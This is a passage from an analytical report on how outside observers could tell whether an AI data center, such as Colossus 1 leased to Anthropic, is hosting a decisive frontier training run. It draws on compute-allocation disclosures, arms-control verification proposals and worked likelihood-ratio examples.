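Anthropic's presence at the site is more certain than what it does there now. The company said the capacity would directly help subscribers to two of its Claude plans, and it raised usage limits on the day of the announcement, so serving users was very probably the main purpose at first. But Anthropic also said in the announcement that it both trains and runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, and Converge Digest's *SpaceXAI Taps Colossus 1 for Anthropic* describes the system as suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference. The contract runs for three years, and Anthropic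 has not publicly promised to keep training off the site.

Even if Colossus 1 only serves users, it could help a training run elsewhere, because an extra 300 MW for subscribers allows Anthropic to reserve accelerators at another site for training. An observer who studied only Colossus 1 would miss that effect.

The change of tenant was not visible from outside the building. Between September 2025 and February 2026, while the company used the site for its own work, the owner replaced the air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers and finished connecting a third substation. After the tenant changed, an image from June 15, 2026 showed no major difference from February apart from some solar panels next to the building. An analyst who inferred a change of user from these images would have dated it several months too early.

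### How developers divide their computing

A site's tenant would be a better clue to its purpose if developers used most of their computing for one activity. Developers don't publish enough to show whether they do. Some of the best recent figures come from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. One of the three measures is how the company allocates computing. Anthropic says it chose this measure because computing is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

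Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, and research led by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Both figures are shares of research computing, so they don't show how much computing goes to research compared with serving users. They also don't separate experiments from training the next model. The week may not be typical, because a developer's needs change when a large training run starts or finishes.

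Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller disclosure, which an outside auditor would check. They illustrate it with an invented company:

| Use of computing | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
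| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The percentages are not measurements, but the categories show how hard it is to isolate a final training run. The 64% covers experiments, preparing data, training new models and the inference that supports all of these. A company could fill in the table honestly without revealing whether a final training run used most of that share or very little of it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because Dean and Larsen count a model's attempts at tasks as internal inference. The 2% covers answers that are given to customers and later used to help train a model.

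The share for research may be growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labor includes work by AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labor but research computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling both doubles progress. Tadepalli argues that a developer whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more computing. This is an argument about incentives, and Tadepalli didn't measure what Anthropic had done. If it is right, observers should expect more experimental training, which would increase the number of runs that someone could mistake for the decisive one.

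### Moving accelerators between training and serving

A company can change what a large site is used for within months, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. It moved its training to another site, then let Anthropic, a competitor, take over Colossus 1 within about a month of announcing the deal. Because the notice period is 90 days, the site could change users again in about three months. Musk also reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, which Willison described as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

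The evidence on hourly changes is indirect. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic lowered peak-hour usage limits for some users of its programming tool, Claude Code. Demand at those hours therefore strained the accelerators that Anthropic had assigned to users. At quieter times some of those accelerators would have been less busy, giving the company a good reason to use them for other work.

The peak-hour limits also suggest that Anthropic didn't move enough accelerators from research to make up for the shortage. Moving them may have been technically difficult, or Anthropic may have considered the research more important than its subscribers' convenience.

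Some kinds of training are easier to fit around user demand than others. A developer can run a small experiment overnight and stop it in the morning. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks can run on spare inference capacity, as long as they don't delay the update too long. A large synchronous run is the least flexible, because it needs its whole cluster all the time. If a developer switches chips between training and inference by the hour, the decisive run is therefore likely to be on the part of the site that isn't switched.

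Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a breakdown every two weeks, which would average out daily changes. The log behind it would record the time, GPU type and number of GPU-hours for each job. An auditor could use the log to follow a chip from one use to the next, which the published summary would not allow.

### How much of a site a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

Regulators and researchers often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ is a common legal threshold for a frontier model. If a run achieves 35% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed on average, it needs

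10²⁶ / (0.35 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.44 × 10¹¹ H100-seconds

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so completing the run in that time needs about 16,700 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 uses 340 MW of IT power for 276,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,230 watts each. At that rate, the run would use 20.6 MW of IT power, or nearly 25 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Operations | H100-equivalents for 100 days | IT power | Share of Colossus 1 |
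|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,670 | 2 MW | 0.6% |
| 10²⁶ | 16,700 | 21 MW | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 167,000 | 206 MW | 61% |

The answer depends on several assumptions. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half the speed, would double the number of accelerators needed. A developer might also want to finish in 20 days, which would take about 84,000 H100-equivalents and 103 MW.

Reinforcement learning could matter as much, because token generation often runs far below a chip's peak speed. If a third of the operations ran at 10% of peak speed and the rest at 35%, the run would need about 30,600 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 38 MW. That is still only 11% of Colossus 1.

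On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave an actual figure to compare with this calculation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much training the company does. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reported a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

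In 2025, according to Willison, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Later models may well have been much bigger but still below 10²⁶. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, though it is a guess that those models are the exceptions. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need much of a large site for 100 days, so size would again help rule sites out.

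Size rules out few sites for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2, with 1.112 million H100-equivalents, could support 66 such runs at once. McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, because 10²⁶ could miss capable models. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 2 MW for 100 days. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. That concern is justified for agreements that rely only on monitoring the largest sites, but less so for those that also require chip counts or inspections of developers.

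The cost of the example run also suggests that final training can be a small part of a developer's computing. If Anthropic's monthly payment of $1.25 billion to SpaceX covered only Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $6.20 an hour. The payment also covers capacity at Colossus 2, so the true average is lower. The run's roughly 40 million H100-equivalent hours would therefore cost at most $250 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The run would be about 2.5% of that, and the rest would pay for experiments, other training and serving users. Anthropic's other suppliers may charge different prices, but those would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

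### What the tenant and the size say about a decisive run

Identifying the tenant helps because many AI sites have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An observer at that time who knew nothing about a site's user might therefore have put the chance that a leading developer was using it below 50%. Learning that one of these five was the only tenant would at least double that chance. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow, so the same discovery will gradually become less informative.

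But a leading developer has several sites, and a decisive run may occupy a small part of one of them. Anthropic is the only user that Epoch AI lists for New Carlisle (818,000 H100-equivalents), two Amazon sites in Mississippi (about 510,000, as projected for September 2026, and 170,000) and Colossus 1 (276,000). If the only clue were capacity, an observer might divide the chances in proportion to it:

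New Carlisle: 818,000 / 1,774,000 ≈ 46%

Colossus 1: 276,000 / 1,774,000 ≈ 16%

Both percentages are too high, since the total leaves out what Anthropic rents from Google and Microsoft and at Colossus 2. The method also assumes that Anthropic has a decisive run under way and that every accelerator is equally likely to be part of it. Anthropic's statement that Colossus 1 would help subscribers is a reason to go below 16% for that site, but not to zero, because a run might need only a small part of the site.

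A shared cloud campus is only slightly less likely to host a decisive run than a campus of the same size with one tenant. Even a tenant with a tenth of Fairwater Atlanta would have about 77,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what the example run needs. Sharing lowers the likelihood more when none of the known tenants develops frontier models, or when the run would need most of the campus.

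Very large size is also weak evidence of training by itself, since serving a popular model can fill a large site too. Size is most informative when there is other evidence that the developer's next model will need an unusually large training run.

A direct statement that links a model to a site can outweigh all of this. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Investors can sue over false information in such a filing, so it deserves more trust than a social media post. It also answers the questions of tenant, activity and importance together, which no image or power reading can do. But it doesn't show how much of Colossus 2 the run was using, and the run may well have ended by December.

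## What arms-control and deterrence researchers say can be seen

SpaceX told investors where it was training Grok 5, but a government that was breaking a treaty would have reason to hide its training sites. Researchers who work on agreements between rival states have therefore tried to judge what one state could learn about another's AI sites from outside. Most think a foreign government could find a very large site. They are much less confident that it could find a small one, or tell what a site of either size was computing.

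### Early doubts about images and ownership

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that knowing the location and owners of large concentrations of AI chips gives only limited information about how the chips are used. Most of the data centers outside China that could train large models belonged to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rented out much of the capacity. The researchers wanted these companies to identify their customers and report heavy use to regulators.

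Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim both worked on that paper. Later in 2024, they doubted that satellite images reveal much about chips or power. Epoch AI's estimates have since answered much of the doubt about power. But even perfect information about chips and power would not solve the problem of rented capacity, as the change of tenant at Colossus 1 showed.

In a report dated November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that satellite photography would be ready within a year to detect the construction of data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure. They were less sure it could distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and noted that even other industrial buildings might be mistaken for them. They suggested that cooling could be the key difference.

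Epoch AI later based its method on cooling. The dozens of sites in its *AI Data Centers* are good evidence that analysts can recognize and measure a large AI site once they have a reason to look at it. The sites are weaker evidence that analysts could sort unlabeled data centers into AI and conventional ones, because Epoch AI usually knows from the start who owns a building and what chips the owner has been buying.

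The two projects also deal with very different owners. Most of Epoch AI's sites belong to American companies that apply for permits and announce their plans, while Scher and Thiergart considered a state that might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement. Huawei's campus at Horinger is closer to that case because it is in China, but even there Epoch AI had company documents and a local government announcement.

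### Hopes for heat and electricity

Wasil, Reed and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (August 2024). They called infrared imaging "particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers" because AI hardware gives off so much heat. They also thought that electricity use could reveal unauthorized sites or training runs.

Scher and Thiergart added that a data center might be recognizable by its heat, because constantly running chips could keep it within a narrow range of temperatures all day. Later evidence gives less support to identifying sites by heat than to photography. Thermal images have clearly shown which gas turbines were running, but nobody has published a test of whether such images can distinguish AI sites from other buildings that are warm day and night.

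Electricity use has the same drawback. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady load of 10 megawatts (MW) is large enough for a utility to notice, but other customers have such loads too. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock. An unusual load therefore justifies a closer look at a building but is not enough to conclude that it houses AI.

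Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent that suggests a more modest use of satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Checking a declaration is much easier than searching a whole country, because the agency knows where to look and what it should find. Wasil and colleagues also proposed that states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear treaties.

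### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart did not want an agreement to depend on finding secret data centers. They thought the search might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered, but they expected much smaller sites to matter too.

Scher and Thiergart's main reason was that a training run no longer has to happen in one place. A state could divide a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and there were already around 500 data centers in the world above 10 MW. They supposed that this might cost 30% more than using a single site, which a determined government could afford. Experiments since then, such as NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Virginia, have made their assumption more plausible, although none has approached the size of a frontier run.

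Scher and Thiergart also argued that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. At the time, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data center would mean visiting many with no AI chips, including some that governments consider highly sensitive. Far fewer factories make advanced chips. They counted under 20 that mattered, and an inspector could follow new chips from those factories to the buildings where companies install them.

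Tracking is harder for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data, which attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in a general category for China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. They expected that investigators could also trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

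That number caps the size of a hidden cluster, since chips accounted for elsewhere can't be in it. The cap is not very reassuring, because at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 MW per 10,000 accelerators, a million accelerators would need about 1,000 MW, as much as the largest sites use today. A site that size would be extremely difficult to hide for other reasons, so the records and the images are most useful together.

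### How small a site an outsider could find

The most hopeful estimates come from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Its members, led by the United States and China, would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.

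Scher and colleagues think that finding sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy and that finding those with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion in 2026. The table compares these judgments with how quickly a site of each size could complete a training run, if its accelerators achieved half their peak 8-bit speed:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), if nobody is hiding the site |
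|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult | No distinctive outward sign |

Whether outside observation is good enough depends on the limit an agreement sets. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a site too small to notice would usually need years to exceed it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks, and satellites might never identify the site. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

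The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because Koopmanschap and Barten built on Scher and colleagues' framework. Scher and colleagues offer their figures as a judgment and report no test of them. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10,000 relies on Clymer's small experiment with a program that recognizes data centers.

Both papers also give the threshold in computing capacity, although what a satellite can detect is cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If a building becomes noticeable at 10 MW and the trend continues, the same building will hold about ten times as much computing capacity in five years:

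1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

A site with 100,000 of today's H100-equivalents could then be as hard to find as one with 10,000 is now. Better training methods would make sites even harder to find by reducing the computation needed for a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

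Deliberate concealment adds to the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 and say this question needs more research. Their "mostly detectable" judgment doesn't necessarily apply to a state that is trying hard to avoid notice.

### What happens after an observer finds a site

Under the draft treaty, any networked group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility would be a violation, so an observer who found one would not have to decide whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. Satellite images would still only raise a suspicion, and inspectors would visit to confirm it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters draw as much power as large data centers.

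Under the plan's timetable, monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by the tenth day for those above 1,000 and by the hundredth for those above 100. The smallest would take up to two years. For clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, the plan relies much more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers than on images.

To determine whether a declared site is being used for training, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips rather than rely on any outside observation. As the table shows, occasional checks would be inadequate because 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the treaty's limit in 2.8 hours, while the Landsat satellite passes over a site every 16 days. They hope eventually to replace inspectors with security features in the chips, which they expect to take two to five years to develop.

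Scher and Thiergart had already suggested that an inspector could distinguish training from permitted work by reading the code of an approved inference job while measuring its power use, then comparing later readings with that record. This would avoid much of the difficulty faced by classifiers that were not trained on a site's normal work. But the inspector would need temporary access to code that the operator may regard as one of its most valuable secrets.

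The other method limits how much data a group of chips can exchange with the rest of the site. Suppose 128 accelerators may send out only 0.4 megabytes per second, enough for about 100,000 text tokens at 4 bytes each. The 2 terabytes of gradients for a trillion-parameter model would then take

2 × 10¹² / (4 × 10⁵) = 5 million seconds

or about 58 days for one exchange. The chips could serve text but could hardly take part in an ordinary large training run. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit, and it could also prevent the chips from serving images or video. Inspectors would have to check the cables and watch them with cameras, so this method too depends on access.

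### Combining observation with meters and people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) describes how rival states could combine such methods. The group includes Heim, and most of its members work at RAND, a policy research organization. The paper divides the problem into four tasks: confirming that a state's declared computing jobs are what it says they are, that those jobs follow the rules, that known sites are not doing anything else, and that there are no hidden sites.

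Satellite and thermal images help find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues list them among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to complete any of the verification tasks. They would use images mainly to choose places to inspect. Their optimism about verification as a whole is based on their six main methods: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

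Baker and colleagues consider power readings too coarse to show on their own whether a site is following rules on particular kinds of AI work. They are more hopeful about "compute accounting", in which an inspector uses power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done and compares the estimate with the jobs the operator has declared. Secure computers rerun parts of those jobs to check that they are real.

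A site with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 35% of peak speed would need about 40 million, so inspectors could rule one out if they could verify that more than 200 million chip-hours, or 83%, went to other work. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for 99.9% of the total, because a run of that size takes only about 281,000 chip-hours at half of peak speed.

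Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings are nowhere near that accurate as a measure of computation. Baker and colleagues list the relationship between a workload and its power use as an unsolved research problem. For now, the method could plausibly rule out a training run that occupied much of a site, but not a small one.

Their framework also shows why outside observation matters even if inspectors have excellent access elsewhere. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever task the inspectors did worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four:

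P(detection) ≈ min(P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄)

If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 40% of hidden ones, the overall chance of detection is about 40%, and better meters would not raise it. This is the strongest reason to keep improving satellite searches despite their limits. Baker and colleagues put more trust in people, since a hidden project would need many of them and any one might reveal it. GPT-4's developers credited 287 contributors and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of those who built and ran the data centers.

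### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state aggressively tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

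The threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected states to learn about such projects largely through espionage. They recognized that a state might attack a data center that was only running consumer services, and to reduce that risk they suggested that states use the threat to demand inspections. So even this proposal, which can start without a treaty, does not assume that outside observation is enough.

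In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear analogy. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under the new doctrine it would have to act before its rival succeeded. The new doctrine therefore depends much more on observation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to judge whether a rival was close to building a dangerous AI system.

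David Abecassis of MIRI responded in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would require clearer red lines, set early enough for rivals to react. He later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which includes rules for deterrence. A member could take "protective actions" against a project only with credible evidence of a violation and, except in emergencies, only after trying measures such as sanctions. The member would have to state publicly which activities and facilities it was acting against, and the treaty's governing council would review the decision.

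This arrangement solves part of the observability problem because inspectors can check for undeclared clusters instead of judging how close a company is to superintelligence, which no photograph can show. Without a treaty, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of accelerators is an ordinary commercial investment. Epoch AI's database contains many sites that could support a frontier training run, so a state that treated size as proof of danger would have to regard much of the AI industry as a threat.

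Whether an observer also needs to distinguish training from inference depends on which danger it fears. The draft treaty limits training, so inspectors need to recognize it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were especially worried about AI systems that do AI research on their own and speed up their own improvement. Much of that research would be inference, with finished models writing code and planning experiments. A perfect detector of training would miss this inference and would flag many ordinary training runs. Anthropic's figure for AI-led research came from the company's own records, and no outside instrument could have measured it.

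Researchers disagree most over cooperation from the observed state. Satellites need no permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the country's airspace and that obtaining power records requires help from its utilities. Nearly all of Baker and colleagues' main methods also work best, or only work, if the state lets in inspectors or equipment. The main exception is national intelligence, and they call its effectiveness unclear.

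Cooperation also gives an observer ways to follow up on weak evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to an ambiguous reading by asking for an explanation, investigating further, demanding closer monitoring or requesting a temporary pause before anyone imposes penalties. A state relying on deterrence alone has fewer options, and may have to either ignore a large site whose purpose it doesn't know or risk acting against one that only serves customers.

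## Combining the evidence into a probability

A state that finds a large site and can't send inspectors has to rely on indicators such as size, tenant, layout and heat, each of which is weak evidence of training by itself. Several together can be strong evidence, but only if they don't reflect the same fact. The probability that the site is used for training also depends on how common large training runs are.

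### Likelihood ratios

Evidence is strong if it turns up much more often when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a single number:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose 90% of sites with a large training job and 30% of other sites are above a certain size. Learning that a site is above that size has a ratio of 90/30, or 3, which counts toward training. Learning that it is smaller has a ratio of 10/70, or about 0.14, which counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would make no difference.

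To use the ratio, an observer converts a probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probability of the evidence is usually harder to estimate for the case where the hypothesis is false than for the case where it is true, because the false case covers everything else a site could be doing: serving users, renting capacity to many customers, running small experiments or standing idle.

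### A worked example

In this example, an observer estimates the probability that one large synchronous training job is using most of a site this month. The observer starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how often these features occur at the two kinds of site.

| Evidence | Sites with such a job (illustrative) | Other sites (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio |
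|---|---|---|---|
| Very large size | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| A single tenant that develops AI | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Layout that suits one cluster | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Steady heat, day and night | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 21.6. The new odds are 21.6/9, or 2.4, which is a probability of 2.4/3.4, or about 71%.

This is too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the features occur independently within each group of sites. On that assumption, only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2%, of the other sites would be very large, have a single AI tenant and have a suitable layout. The real share is probably higher, since a developer that decides to build a flagship campus gets all three features at once. If 6% of the other sites and 30% of training sites have all three, the ratio for the combination is 30/6, or 5, instead of 18.

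With steady heat, the total ratio is then 5 × 1.2 = 6, which gives odds of 6/9 and a probability of 40%. Counting one fact three times had raised the probability above 50%.

### Adding a power meter

Suppose an inspector attaches a power meter that detects 96% of such jobs and gives a false alarm at 1% of other sites, the rates Kimpson and colleagues achieved on simulated records. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 96, far higher than the combined ratio for all the other evidence.

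At a 40% probability, 400 of every 1,000 sites with the same outward features as this one have a large training job. The meter detects 384 of those jobs and gives a false alarm at 6 of the other 600 sites. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore 384/390, or about 98.5%. If the meter detects nothing, the chance of a large job falls to 16/610, or 2.6%.

The 98.5% depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which could be much higher at real sites. Suppose one in ten of the sites without a large job has some other load with a regular cycle that always sets off the meter. Those 60 sites all produce false alarms, the remaining 540 produce about 5, and the probability falls to 384/449, or 85%.

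### Whether it is the decisive run

If one such job in five is the decisive run (another illustrative figure), the probability that this one is decisive is 0.985 × 0.2, or about 20%. Better power readings would barely raise that probability, because it would be 20% even if the observer were certain that a large job was running.

One in five may even be too high. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. A developer with that much capacity can run large experiments that never become products.

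Information about the developer is more useful at this stage. For example, a job is more likely to be decisive if it is much larger than any the company has run before. OpenAI's president described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If such information raised the estimate of one in five to four in five, the resulting probability would rise from 20% to 79%.

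The 20% also applies only to a job that uses most of the site. A decisive run could occupy a small part of the same campus, so the chance that the site hosts a decisive run of any size is higher than 20%.

### Choosing the starting probability

The observer started at 10%, but other starting points are defensible. The table keeps the ratio of 6 for the outward evidence and changes only the starting probability:

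| Starting probability | After the outward evidence | After a meter alarm | After an alarm, if one other site in ten has a look-alike load | Decisive run, after an alarm with no look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 6% | 85% | 35% | 17% |
| 10% | 40% | 98.5% | 85% | 20% |
| 30% | 72% | 99.6% | 96% | 20% |

Without a meter, the starting probability matters more than any single indicator. A good meter makes the starting probability matter much less for sites where it is 1% or more, but an inspector who checked thousands of ordinary buildings would still get mostly false alarms.

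A reasonable starting probability is the estimated share of similar sites that have a large training job this month. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW, including 110 to 225 above 100 MW. These are 70% confidence intervals, based on the number of sites that big technology companies reported and on the world's total data center power use. If ten of the sites above 10 MW had a large training job, the starting probability would be between 0.8% and 3%. The ten is a guess, though Pilz and Heim did think that only a small fraction of large data centers hosted large AI clusters and that training-only sites were uncommon.

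Their count is now out of date because companies have since built many more facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it was probably too low even at the time, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021, but some are unfinished and others may never open.

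For a site that already appears to be a large AI data center, Epoch AI's list of 96 such sites gives a better starting probability. If ten of them have a large training job, that probability is about 10%. But the list covers only about half of the world's AI computing capacity, so some of the ten jobs could be elsewhere. Epoch AI also has a dataset of more than 500 large computing clusters used for AI, including some smaller than the sites on the list. Ten jobs among 500 clusters would give 2%.

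An observer who chooses a narrower group should not count its defining features again as evidence. Every site on the list of 96 is for AI, so finding AI hardware at one of them should not raise the probability again. Size still helps somewhat, because the sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, but the ratio should come from comparing the site with others on the list, not with data centers in general.

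### How probable a judgment is and how good its evidence is

Two probabilities can be equal even when the evidence for one is much better. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and studying it for longer won't change that. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a site might also say there is a 50% chance that it is a frontier AI training site, but one document could move that estimate to 5% or 95%.

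US intelligence agencies have published rules for expressing this difference. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines seven terms for probability, which would describe the example like this:

| Term | Probability | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Large job, if the meter detects nothing (2.6%) |
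| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Decisive run, after an alarm (just under 20%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Large job, from outward evidence (40%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None |
| Likely | 55–80% | Large job, if the observer ignores the overlap (71%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Large job, after an alarm, with look-alike loads (85%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Large job, after an alarm, without look-alike loads (98.5%) |

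Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. An analyst could write: "A large training job is unlikely to be using most of this site. We have low confidence in this judgment because we guessed how often training sites have these features."

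Low confidence is appropriate there because the probability depends heavily on the combined ratio for size, tenant and layout. It would be 29% if that ratio were 3 instead of 5, and 57% if it were 10.

Probability and confidence are harder to keep separate when the probability is very high or low. In a 2019 paper that the government later released, the National Intelligence University (2024), a federal college for intelligence officers, argued that the same factors determine both measures and that agencies defined confidence inconsistently. The paper's example of a nonsensical pair is "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence." This criticism applies to the meter. An analyst who doubts that the simulated false-alarm rate holds at real sites should include that doubt in the calculation and report something closer to 85%, rather than 98.5% with low confidence.

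In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried another format, which used percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in its sources, but later dropped it. A similar format could work well for data centers because the quality of the evidence varies widely from one question to another. A tenant's name might come from a securities filing, while the claim that the tenant is training a model might be a guess.

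ODNI also wants analysts to state their assumptions, consider other explanations and identify what would change their judgment. An analyst who suspects that a site is used for training might reconsider if a filing named a different tenant, a regular power cycle stopped, or a statement indicated that the developer trained its new model elsewhere.

### Which errors are likely

The most obvious false positive is a flagship campus that only serves users. In the example, an observer who assumed that every site with all four outward features was a training site would be wrong 60% of the time.

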